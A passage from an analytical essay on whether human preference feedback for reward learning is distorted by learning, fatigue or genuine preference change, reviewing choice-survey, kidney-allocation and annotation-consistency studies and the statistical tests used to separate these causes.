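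In the study by Campbell and colleagues, about 60% of the respondents who changed, or 20.5% of the whole sample, were in the two classes that differed in both the early and late phases. Most of the rest differed only in the early phase, and hardly any differed only in the late phase. These shares support a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, where they state that nearly all respondents who changed showed both learning and fatigue.

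In this model, "fatigue" means only that late answers differ in some way from middle ones. Among respondents whose scale changed, β was more than 15 times as high in the early phase as in the middle, so their early answers were more consistent than their middle ones. The late-phase estimate is even higher, though its standard error is larger than the estimate itself. These estimates give no evidence that these respondents grew careless towards the end.

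The respondents whose weights changed look unusual too. Their sensitivity to cost was about 40 times the usual level in the early phase and about 60 times in the late phase. They also had a much stronger dislike of doing nothing than other respondents, and in the late phase they had no clear preference for saving more fish. Someone with these preferences rejects the free option of doing nothing and chooses the cheaper of the two schemes. Some respondents might fall back on that rule when tired, but others might follow it throughout.

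The model has no class for a respondent who always takes the cheaper scheme. Campbell and colleagues let people differ in how much they valued the fish, but they gave everyone in the stable class the same cost weight, partly because this made willingness to pay easier to calculate. Such a respondent therefore fits best in the class whose weights differ in both the early and the late phase, because that class describes 12 of her 16 answers correctly. It wrongly describes the four in the middle as ordinary answers.

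If many people in that class were actually stable, the fit should improve as the middle phase gets shorter, wherever it falls. Campbell and colleagues tried all 15 ways of dividing the questions into phases of at least four, and all the results follow this pattern.

| Questions in the middle phase | Divisions tried | Log-likelihood, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | −6,993 to −7,048 |
| 5 | 4 | −7,072 to −7,099 |
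| 6 | 3 | −7,129 to −7,149 |
| 7 | 2 | −7,178 to −7,193 |
| 8 | 1 | −7,215 |

The position of the middle phase affects the fit far less than its length does. A middle phase of questions 5 to 8 fits only 14 units worse than one of questions 9 to 12, although the two share no questions. Adding one question to the 5-to-8 phase worsens the fit by 74 units. If people learned at first and tired later, their answers should settle during a particular stretch, and moving the middle phase away from that stretch should noticeably worsen the fit.

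Campbell and colleagues interpret the same comparison as a sign that learning lasts long and fatigue sets in late, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out changes in decision rules. Refitting the model with a class for people who put cost first throughout would check this directly. If everyone whose weights seemed to differ in both phases belonged to that class, the share of participants classed as stable would rise from 66% to 77%.

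The final estimates also depend on the choice of model. Willingness to pay to save one species was about €40 in the model with seven classes and €25 in the simplest one, and it ranged from about €30 to €59 depending on where the phases began and ended. Trying to correct for fatigue can therefore change the estimate more than the fatigue would have.

### From toll roads to robot arms

No single feature of the surveys explains why their results differ. Length doesn't, since consistency fell over 12 questions in one study and held up over 16 in others. Familiarity with the subject doesn't seem to either, since most respondents in the fish survey appear to have been stable, even though Rolfe and colleagues expected noisier choices about unfamiliar environmental goods. Hess and colleagues found no obvious link between their results and the type of survey or sample. But Savage and Waldman (2008)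 compared postal and online versions of a survey and found that only the online respondents got worse as they went along.

These surveys provide little evidence about how stakes affect answers, because the choices were hypothetical and respondents in Atlanta never paid the tolls they chose. The owner of a household robot may stay attentive for longer than a paid participant in a robot study, because she has to live with the motions she picks.

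The surveys give little reason to expect β to fall steadily over a session of about 15 queries, like the one with the Fetch robot, but more reason to distrust the opening answers. Campbell and colleagues note that several studies, including those by Hess and colleagues and Czajkowski and colleagues, found that the first choice produced different values and scales from the later ones. People comparing two clips side by side might also favor the left-hand one, as in the Danish survey, and a learner without a term for screen position would count this habit as a preference for whatever the left-hand clips had in common.

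Early answers are probably worse when participants compare videos than when they fill in a survey. A survey states its attributes in words and numbers, such as a journey of 20 minutes with a toll of $2, so the respondent knows how the options differ. Someone who compares two videos of a robot arm has to notice the differences herself, and may need several clips to see that height varies. A survey therefore largely fixes φₜ, while videos let it change. Survey results therefore probably understate how much participants in robot studies learn.

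Active learning also makes a question's content depend on its position in the session. The surveys that Hess and colleagues used avoided this by shuffling the questions. Many active learners select pairs whose outcome they can't yet predict, and late in a session these tend to be close calls, so the owner will make more mistakes even if her β never changes. The learner can allow for this only if its features capture what she cares about, as with the traveller who valued comfort.

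Most of the evidence does not cover very long sessions. *Polarization of Tastes*, an analysis of 144 choices about employment, starts from the dilemma that such sessions create. Early answers are free of fatigue but may not be robust. By the later answers, respondents have consciously formed their preferences but may be too tired to report them well. The same dilemma applies to people who label language-model data for weeks.

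A robot with one owner would also struggle to detect changes of the size that economists have measured. Suppose the owner picks the better motion 75% of the time at first, and β then rises by 23% between the first and second halves of the session, as it did between the first and last questions in the third Atlanta sample. Even if the robot already knew her weights exactly, it would need about 700 answers in each half before the rise was twice its standard error.

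## Do people's preferences themselves change within and between sessions?

People have little time to change their minds during a survey that takes one sitting. For tasks that resemble reward learning, the most detailed multi-session records come from people who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. How to interpret those records depends on an older dispute about whether people have preferences before anyone asks.

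### Settled and constructed preferences

Economists traditionally assume that people already have preferences and that their choices reveal them. Many psychologists argue instead that people often construct a preference as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. Much of their evidence comes from changing the form of a question. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported preference reversals in 1971. As Griffin, Liu and Khan (2005) describe them, people will often choose gamble A over gamble B, yet offer more money for B when they price the two separately. Someone with a single settled ranking of the gambles would do both only by mistake.

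The two views predict different results when a robot's owner compares the same pair of motions at query 5 and again at query 50. If her preference is settled, only noise can make her answers differ. Suppose she values motion A over motion B by 1 and her β is 2, as in the first section's example. She then picks A 88% of the time, so her two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%, whether the queries are five minutes or five days apart. If she constructs her preference each time, swapping the clips' positions or showing her a collision just beforehand could change her answer.

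Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They think people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. Someone buying a first baby stroller may not know whether a heavy one will feel sturdy or just be hard to steer, or how much weight should matter. A parent who has owned a heavy stroller knows both. On this view, the robot owner's early answers would conflict with her later ones, but the later ones would increasingly agree with each other.

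Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, argue that memory defines most of what people like. That would help explain how a preference can be constructed yet fairly stable, since someone who draws on the same memories each time will often reach the same answer.

An owner may give stable answers without having held the preference all along. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) discusses experiments in which people thought about the digits of their social security number before deciding what to pay for a bottle of wine. The digits affected their offers, and people can stay consistent with such an arbitrary starting point in later decisions, which is called coherent arbitrariness. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience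 was good or bad, even after sampling it. An owner could therefore guess at the first few queries and stick to her guesses, and the robot would learn a consistent preference that its own questions had helped to create.

It is less clear how long such effects last. *The Synthesis of Preference* cites Simonson's complaint that most experiments in this field don't test whether an effect persists over time or in repeated choices.

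### Practice with unpleasant noises

Hoeffler and Ariely tested their middle position using annoying sounds, about which nobody was likely to have settled views. They had 84 students listen to sounds that varied in loudness, length and how many points they earned the students, which counted towards their pay. For the first 20 trials, the students were in four groups. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and another read the descriptions and heard the sounds. The other two groups chose between pairs of sounds and heard the one they picked. One of these groups had easy choices between identical noises with different payments, while the other had to trade noise against money.

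Everyone then compared ten new sounds in all 45 possible pairs, hearing each sound they chose, and divided 100 points among the ten by how much they liked each. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had chosen a sound over one she later gave more points. In the group that had heard the sounds without choosing, violations fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. They also fell significantly in the other groups, except the one that had practised on hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard trade-offs had already stabilised that group's preferences. However, the total number of violations did not differ significantly in any of their planned comparisons between groups.

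The decline has other possible explanations. The students gave their final ratings right after their last choices, so even if a student's weights drifted aimlessly throughout, her late choices would match those ratings better than her early choices would. A student with fixed weights whose choices became less noisy would show the same decline.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about confidence. Students used a slider to record both their choice and how sure they were of it. Those who had practised on easy choices were surer than those who had practised on hard ones, but no more consistent. A robot should therefore not treat its owner's stated certainty as a measure of how stable her preferences are.

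In a second experiment, 182 students looked at pairs of products such as microwaves and bicycles. Half chose one from each pair, and half only read about the products. All then rated the importance of each feature and gave a range of acceptable values around each rating. Those who had chosen gave narrower ranges, which Hoeffler and Ariely interpret as a sign of more stable preferences. The evidence for this difference is weak, because their reported p-value of 0.055 matches a one-sided test and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.11. They also told the students to rate importance for the average student, so the ranges partly measure confidence about what other people want.

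### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, recorded choices over days instead of minutes. In each comparison, participants chose which of two imaginary patients should have priority for the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they stood to gain, their time on the waiting list, their drinking habits and their past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Sessions lasted 22 minutes on average, with about 45 hours between them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

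Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest, most features favoured the same patient. In one of the harder ones, the first patient had three dependent children and a normal weight, but had committed two violent crimes and had one drink a day. The other was obese and had no children, no crimes and no drinking. In the two hardest, four features favoured one patient and four favoured the other.

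Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match her more frequent answer:

response stability = times she gave her more frequent answer / times she saw the comparison

Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who flipped a coin would average 62% over ten presentations and 66% over six, because one answer usually gets ahead by luck. Participants chose their less frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

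Keswani and colleagues argue that this is not just random noise, because people were less stable on comparisons that were difficult for them. But the Boltzmann choice rule predicts the same pattern for someone whose θ and β never change, since she makes more mistakes when the options have similar rewards. Their measure of difficulty also creates some of the association between difficulty and instability. They fit weights to each person's answers and call a comparison difficult if the two patients' weighted scores are close. A person who answers noisily gets small fitted weights, so every comparison looks difficult for her, and she also changes her answers more often.

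Their second measure uses all the answers in a session. They fit a logistic model, which works like the Boltzmann rule with weights to be estimated, to each session separately. The models from two sessions then predict the choices in 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is their agreement, corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

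If two models agree on 85% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. The relative weights of the features, not β, determine which patient a model favours, so a fall in model stability is better evidence of a change in θ than a changed answer is.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a Spearman correlation of −0.12. (Keswani and colleagues call the correlation positive, but the number they report is negative and they describe a decline.) Spearman's measure compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, so the relationship is weak, and the time between sessions explains about 1.4% of the variation in rank.

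The decline in agreement is weak, but it is better evidence of changing preferences than the changed answers are, because constant noise would lower agreement equally at every gap between sessions. Noise that varied between sessions could still produce the decline. For example, if people were confused in the first session and consistent afterwards, the model for the first session would agree poorly with all the others. Over five sessions, the first is on average 2.5 sessions away from the others, which are on average only 1.7 sessions apart. Agreement would therefore fall as the gap grew, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

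### How much noise alone can explain

In an earlier, smaller project, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked similar kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed 19 participants in a first study, which described each patient by four features, and 52 in a second, which used five. In the second study, people gave their more frequent answer at least 99% of the time on uncontroversial comparisons and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated comparison.

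Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On controversial comparisons, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 for their usual choice. They also had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks can't account for much. Answers were less stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. For this analysis, Boerstler and colleagues rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, which avoids the problem with the later measure of difficulty.

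Active learning algorithms that favour close choices therefore rely on people's least consistent answers. In their earlier paper, Keswani and colleagues conclude that the value of active learning depends on how much a person's preferences and answers are expected to vary.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to each session and measured how often the models agreed, without correcting for chance. For comparison, they did the same with answers from a simulated participant who always followed a fixed list of priorities, such as favouring the patient who had waited longer.

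| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Sixty answers are too few to determine a rule exactly, so the models differed on more than 11% of comparisons even when the rule behind the answers never changed. That accounts for over half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining 7 to 9 points as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated participant never made a mistake, and a person with constant preferences who sometimes errs on close calls would also score below 88%. The fairest comparison would be with a simulated participant who errs as often as the real ones do.

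They were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 points more than with others. This gap is probably too small. Each model in the comparison between people used all of a participant's sessions, which could mean 600 answers, while the models for single sessions used at most 60. The smaller samples made people look less consistent with themselves than they were.

Keswani and colleagues report no similar baseline for the larger study, so it is hard to tell how much of the instability in their models comes from estimating eight weights from 60 answers.

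### Simpler rules

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median of each measure to look for different kinds of change. They estimated how much each feature mattered in each session and summarised these estimates as an entropy. The entropy is 0 if one feature decides everything and about 2.1 if all eight count equally, so a fall means that a person's choices depend on fewer features.

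| Response stability | Model stability | People | Fitted rule over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 147 | Starts simple and becomes simpler |
| High | Low | 49 | Starts more complex and becomes simpler |
| Low | High | 55 | Stays complex |
| Low | Low | 153 | Stays complex, while the weights shift |

The groups are less distinct than the table suggests. Response and model stability are strongly correlated (0.65), and about three-quarters of participants scored high on both or low on both. Differences in β could produce much of this overlap, since a person who answers noisily changes her answers to repeated comparisons and also makes her rule harder to estimate. The division by model stability may also reflect how many sessions people completed. Keswani and colleagues added up the stability between successive sessions without adjusting for missing sessions. Someone who completed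 three sessions therefore has two numbers to add, while someone who completed five has four, so a participant could count as unstable just for leaving early.

For the least stable group, the cumulative shift in feature importance reportedly rose strongly from session to session. This is weak evidence that their preferences changed, because the measure is a running total of squared differences. It can't fall, and estimation error alone would make it rise.

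In two groups, totaling 196 people, participants' rules became simpler, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been tired and saved effort by looking only at the feature they cared about most. Or they may have started with a complicated view of who deserves a kidney and worked out, over hundreds of choices, what really mattered to them.

If people's answers changed because they were tired, a system should learn from the early ones, which they gave while still considering every feature. It should learn from the later ones if people's judgement had matured, and a method that discounts old answers would then help.

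There is some evidence on each side. Ordinary tiredness should fade in the two days between sessions, although boredom with the study could build up. On Hoeffler and Ariely's account, people should also settle on a rule as they face hard trade-offs. But the people whose rules became simpler tended to say at the end that more features mattered to them than their choices suggested. Someone who had concluded that waiting time should determine the choice would probably have said so. However, only people who completed all five sessions answered these final questions, and the groups did not differ significantly when they ranked the features instead of scoring them.

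A third possibility is that practice made people more consistent without changing their preferences. When answers are noisy, a fitted model gives some weight to features that the person ignores, which raises the entropy. As the noise falls, these false weights shrink and the rule looks simpler, even though θ hasn't changed.

### The cost to a learner

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well several models could predict participants' choices. For neural networks that were each trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. The gap was only 5 points for a single GPT-2 model trained on everybody's answers, but this model made more errors than the neural networks in every group.

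Inconsistent answers can raise a learner's error rate even when preferences don't change. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, even a model that knows her preferences perfectly will get about one in five of her answers wrong. Growth in errors over time is better evidence of change. Among networks trained only on the first session, the error rate right after training was already about 10 points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Between the 10th and the 240th question after training, it rose by about 4 points in the least stable group and about 2 in the most stable. Most of the difference was therefore there from the start, as one would expect if people in the least stable group were noisier or harder to model.

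Response stability combines repeats within a session with repeats from different days, so we can't tell from the published averages whether people changed their answers over 20 minutes or over a week. The raw data could distinguish the two, since each repeated comparison appeared twice per session. If answers from different days conflict more often than answers from the same session, constant noise doesn't explain the difference.

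The participants were laypeople answering questions about imaginary kidney patients, so they had no stake in the outcomes. Doctors who allocate real organs may have firmer views, or may find the decisions harder. Of the 1,410 people who began the study, only 29% contributed to the analysis and 9% gave valid answers in all five sessions. People who return for all five sessions are probably more patient than average, and perhaps more consistent.

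Even those who finished took only about eight days, and answers may change more over months. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at other times. He explained this by arguing that many respondents had no real opinion, which he called a non-attitude, and answered anyway. Such a person has no settled θ for a learner to estimate.

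### Conflicting scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the data used to train language models contain many non-attitudes. They searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had rated on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, annotators score a model's responses to prompts, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. A program measured how similar the prompts were, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

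| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Share of all pairs | Median annotator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar pairs, but only a fifth of all pairs conflict. Both figures could be correct if annotators with many pairs were much more consistent than those with few, or if the median excludes annotators who never contradicted themselves. Until it is clear which explanation is right, one fifth is the safer summary of the data.

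Conflicting scores for similar prompts are weaker evidence of changed preferences than conflicting scores for identical ones, because a different item may deserve a different score. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 conflicting pairs had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same response. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring different text.

This matters even more in PluriHarms, which contains no repeated prompts. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider only three of those pairs equivalent. They think one prompt in each of the other four pairs is more harmful. In one of these four, one prompt asks how a school records students' grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about them. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the direction that is correct by the criteria in the paper's appendix.

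Even prompts that look equivalent may differ in ways that matter to annotators. Two prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, one by overriding its boron controls and the other by manipulating boron levels. One annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0. Annotators as a whole also rated the first about 15 points higher, and random inconsistency would tend to average out across a group. The annotators may have reacted to the wording or noticed a difference that Ghafouri and colleagues did not think important.

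The strictest comparison leaves 44 PRISM cases with the same prompt, response and model. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Annotators contradicted themselves by 35 points on average in these cases. The cases don't show how common such contradictions are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them from pairs that already conflicted and didn't report how many identical pairs received similar scores.

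Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 conflicts as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, but they had to infer this from the content. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But an annotator may have been scoring the surrounding conversation or misunderstood the scale.

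If inconsistent annotators also give systematically higher or lower ratings, their answers will bias a learned reward as well as add noise to it. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with more permissive judgements. The scale could produce part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to give inconsistent ratings.

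## Can learning, fatigue and preference change be told apart?

When a robot owner's late answers conflict with her early ones, which answers the robot should rely on depends on why they conflict. Her choices can narrow down the possible causes, but some causes can't be told apart from her choices alone, however many questions she answers.

### Carelessness and indifference

The simplest case involves one feature. Suppose motion A scores 1 higher than motion B on it, the owner's weight θ is 1 and her β is 2. She picks A 88% of the time. If she becomes careless and her β falls to 1, she picks A 73% of the time. If she stays as careful but comes to care half as much about the feature, so that θ falls to 0.5, she also picks A 73% of the time. The choice rule uses only the product of β and θ, which is 1 in both cases, so asking more questions about this feature cannot show whether she became careless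 or her preference changed.

A second feature helps tell learning, fatigue and preference change apart. Suppose the owner cares about keeping the arm low and about clearance from obstacles, and the early answers give products of 2 and 1 for these features.

| What happened to the owner | Late product for a low arm | Late product for clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Her β halved | 1 | 0.5 |
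| She came to care twice as much about clearance | 2 | 2 |
| She stopped caring about clearance | 2 | 0 |
| She got tired and stopped checking clearance | 2 | 0 |

If both products shrink by the same factor, carelessness is the more likely explanation, because a change of mind would rarely affect every feature equally. If their ratio changes, her preferences may have changed. Neither inference is certain, and Campbell and colleagues note that an apparent change in noise may come from all the weights changing in proportion. This ambiguity matters little for a robot with one owner, because the same motion stays best for her either way.

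Economists face the same problem when they compare people. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, show that a standard model whose weights vary between people can already represent differences in scale, because a more consistent person has larger weights on everything. *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* goes further and calls attempts to separate differences in scale from other differences in weights misguided.

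### Comparing the halves of a session

The usual test for a change in ratios comes from Swait and Louviere's *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison* (1993). They pointed out that noisier data produce smaller estimated weights, so two sets of weights can differ in size even when the underlying preferences are the same. Their test compares two sets of choices, which can be the two halves of a session.

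The analyst first fits separate weights to each half. She then fits a joint model, in which the halves share one set of weights but the second half has its own β. If the ratios stayed the same, the joint model should fit almost as well:

LR = 2 × (LL_early + LL_late − LL_joint)

Each LL is a log-likelihood. With K features, the separate models have 2K parameters and the joint model has K + 1, so the analyst compares LR with a χ² distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With one feature, there are zero degrees of freedom and the confound remains. If the joint model is not rejected, a second test with one degree of freedom checks whether β changed. If it is rejected, a single ratio of β between the halves no longer has a clear meaning.

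The Lough Melvin fish survey shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart in practice. When Campbell and colleagues let the average weights differ between phases, the weight on cost was about a quarter smaller in the late phase than in the middle one, and the weight on saving a species about a fifth smaller. That looks like a fall in β, but a fall in β should also have shrunk the respondents' dislike of doing nothing, which barely changed. A model in which only β could change fitted slightly worse, with a log-likelihood of −7,372 against −7,367, but had four fewer parameters.

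Campbell and colleagues took this as a sign that changes in preferences mattered more than changes in noise. They used two criteria that weigh fit against complexity, the AIC and the BIC. The AIC favours changing weights by 2.5 points. The BIC, calculated correctly, favours by at least 15 points the version in which only β changes. Their own BIC figures favour changing weights because they add the number of parameters to the logarithm of the sample size instead of multiplying the two.

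Their more elaborate models, which sort respondents into groups, have the same problem. The model classed 22% of respondents as changing when only weights could change, and the same share when only β could change. When both could change, the shares were 17% for weights and 18% for β. An analyst who allows for only one kind of change will therefore tend to find it, and may mistake some of the other kind for it.

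The last two rows of the table above show a more basic problem. A tired owner may save effort by watching only the height of the arm. Her answers then stop depending on clearance, the ratio changes and the test indicates new preferences, although she would still be annoyed if the robot hit a vase. When one group's late choices no longer depended clearly on the number of species saved, Campbell and colleagues similarly suggested that these respondents might have begun to process the attributes differently. A larger sample would only strengthen the evidence that the ratio had changed.

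### Asking the same question twice

Repeated queries measure noise without any assumption about features or weights. Suppose the owner prefers motion A, and each of her answers is wrong independently with probability e. Two answers disagree if exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement rate = 2e(1 − e)

This rate is 9.5% when e is 0.05 and 18% when e is 0.10. It is the same if she prefers B, so the experimenter can estimate e from it without knowing which option she prefers. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, bases a model of choice on this calculation. He assumes that a person's true preferences may change between sessions but stay fixed within a brief session, so he treats every reversal within a session as the result of error.

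He also argues against deriving error rates from differences in value, as the Boltzmann choice rule does. Someone who can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome will always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but may still be undecided between Rome plus a dollar and Paris. The dollar adds the same value in both choices but makes only the first one easy. Repeating queries avoids this problem because it gives a separate error rate for each question.

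However, an owner who misreads a clip the same way both times gives two matching wrong answers, so the repeat makes her look more accurate than she is.

If she is stationary, the disagreement rate for a query doesn't depend on when she answers it or how long she waits between answers. Suppose instead that her preferred option changes with probability c between the two answers. When it has changed, her answers disagree unless exactly one of them is an error. If d is the disagreement rate from errors alone, the overall rate becomes:

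D = d + c(1 − 2d)

A rise from 10% at short delays to 18% at long ones would therefore mean that her preferred option had changed on 10% of the queries, if her error rate stayed the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 295 repeated pairs at each delay, or nearly 600 in all. One owner answering 15 queries cannot provide that many. Sixty participants with five short and five long repeats each would give 300 pairs per delay, though the researcher would need somewhat more pairs because answers from the same person are related. A rise from 10% to 40% would need only about 32 pairs at each delay.

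The position of the repeats helps distinguish the causes. The next table assumes an error rate of 5%, except where tiredness or practice moves it between 5% and 20%.

| Change between early and late answers | Two early answers disagree | An early and a late answer disagree | Two late answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Tiredness raises errors from 5% to 20% | 9.5% | 23% | 32% |
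| Practice lowers errors from 20% to 5% | 32% | 23% | 9.5% |
| The preferred option changes on 15% of queries | 9.5% | 22% | 9.5% |

The middle column hardly distinguishes the three kinds of change, so a researcher who asks each question once early and once late will learn that something changed but little about what. Repeating questions within each half helps separate noise from a new rule, but the repeats don't show why the rule changed. An owner who starts ignoring clearance to save effort and one who corrects a misreading of the clips would both answer consistently before and after the switch, so both would produce the last row.

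### Reversals over 800 choices

Memory can make answers seem to change more as the delay between repeats grows. If the owner recognises a question from two minutes ago, she may repeat her answer to be consistent, whereas after a week she has to decide again. Researchers therefore try to disguise the repeats, as in the kidney study, or to keep them far apart. In one experiment, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober put at least 23 other choices between two showings of the same pair of gambles.

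In that experiment, 18 people each made 800 choices in a single session, a rare record of such a long session. A typical question offered a 37.5% chance of $25.20 or a 45.8% chance of $22.40. In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) reanalysed a quarter of the choices, in which each person had answered the same ten questions 20 times. For every pair of rounds, he counted how many of the ten answers differed. He then shuffled each question's answers across rounds 100,000 times to see what the counts would be if order didn't matter.

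One test checks whether the counts vary more than they do after shuffling, and the other checks whether the counts grow with the gap between rounds. Eight of the 18 people failed at least one test, which is evidence against stationarity within the session.

The clearest case was a person whose reversals rose steeply with the gap between rounds, with a correlation of 0.91. Birnbaum published this person's answers, so we can compare the early and late rounds. On average, two of the first four rounds disagree on 48% of the questions, an early round and a later one on 50%, and two later rounds on 16%. This pattern is closest to the row for practice. The person answered erratically at first and then settled down, which also fits someone who was still discovering a preference.

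Birnbaum describes this person's first three or four rounds as more like each other than like the later ones. That is true of the first three, which disagree with each other on 40% of the questions and with the later rounds on 55%, but barely true of the first four. Reversals rose with the gap between rounds largely because two rounds that are far apart must include an early one. A rise in reversals with delay is therefore evidence of some change, but noisy early answers can produce it without one settled preference replacing another.

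Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) disputed his conclusion in *Reply*. They used an older test that counts how often a person's answer to a question changes from one showing to the next. If someone picks the first gamble with a constant probability p, 20 answers should contain 38p(1 − p) changes on average. Only about 3% of their 540 tests were significant, no more than chance would produce.

But each of those tests uses only 20 answers. At p = 0.8, a stationary person changes her answer about six times, and the number of changes is significantly low only if it falls to about two. The person with the erratic opening passes this test on all ten questions. Birnbaum's tests combine the ten questions, so they can detect a shift too small to see in any one of them.

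A second, stronger objection comes from Cha and colleagues, who found that Birnbaum's results did not replicate for the same people on two other sets of gambles in the same session. The computer rotated through the sets, so fatigue or practice with the task should have affected all of them. The lack of replication suggests that some of the eight results were due to chance or specific to one kind of gamble, although tests with so few answers will often miss real changes.

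Birnbaum's later experiment collected much more data per person. Twenty-two people answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. For 21 of them, reversals were more common between sessions that were further apart, and the increase was significant for 15. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would occur in about one in 180,000 experiments. Birnbaum found evidence that the true preferences of 14 people changed.

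He explains the increase with a model in which a person's preferences drift a little from session to session, so they are similar in sessions close together. If people instead formed new preferences at random each session, they would reverse their choices more often between sessions than within them, but no more often after ten sessions than after one. Practice in the first few sessions could still explain part of the increase, as it seems to for the person in the earlier experiment.

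### Late questions can be harder questions

All these comparisons assume that early and late questions are equally difficult, but active learning tends to make later questions harder. When a robot has little information about its owner, it can find pairs for which half its hypotheses predict that she will strongly prefer A and the other half predict that she will strongly prefer B. She finds such a question easy whichever half is right. After many answers, the remaining hypotheses agree about most pairs and differ mainly on those she values almost equally.

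Suppose her β stays at 2, but the difference in value between the two motions in each question shrinks from 1 to 0.25 over the session. Her error rate then rises from 12% to 38%. An analyst who assumed the difference was still 1 would conclude that β had fallen to 0.5 and mistake the harder questions for severe fatigue.

The size of the problem depends on how the robot selects its questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) compares two methods. One of them, volume removal, selects the question whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses. A robot using this method to learn how fast to reach for a plate may ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which she can't tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing her the same motion twice is an optimal question under this method, even though her answer would reveal nothing about her preferences.

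Their alternative, information gain, subtracts the owner's expected uncertainty from the robot's:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty if the robot knew her weights

The method gives a low score to a pair that she finds nearly equal, because her answer would be close to random even if the robot had her exact weights. In simulations, this method reduced wrong answers most early in the session. The simulated participants followed a fixed rule, so the uneven error rate came entirely from the choice of questions. Volume removal has the opposite risk, because hard questions at the start can hide that participants answer less carefully later.

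Because the robot may misjudge how difficult a question is for a participant, a researcher testing for change should choose some queries before the session and insert them at random positions. Across many participants, each of these queries then comes early about as often as late, so its difficulty can't produce a trend. Carlsson and Martinsson (2001), cited by Campbell and colleagues, did something similar by giving the same questions to some people early and to others late, and found no sign of learning or fatigue.

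### Response times, attention checks and stated reasons

Since a shortcut and a change of mind can produce exactly the same choices, researchers also look at other evidence.

Response times are easy to record but hard to interpret on their own. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer over the repeated comparisons changed their answers slightly more often, which suggests that they were slow because they found the comparisons difficult. But among people who often changed their answers, those whose fitted rules shifted were faster than those whose rules stayed the same, and their speed may have reflected less thought. The Setswana annotators' early speed-up, by contrast, looked like practice. When people get faster at answering the same query, consistent answers suggest practice and increasingly inconsistent ones suggest carelessness.

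Keswani and colleagues included two attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, in every session. About 13% of the 1,410 people who started the study failed at least one. Everyone in the final analysis had passed every check, but many still changed their answers when a comparison was repeated.

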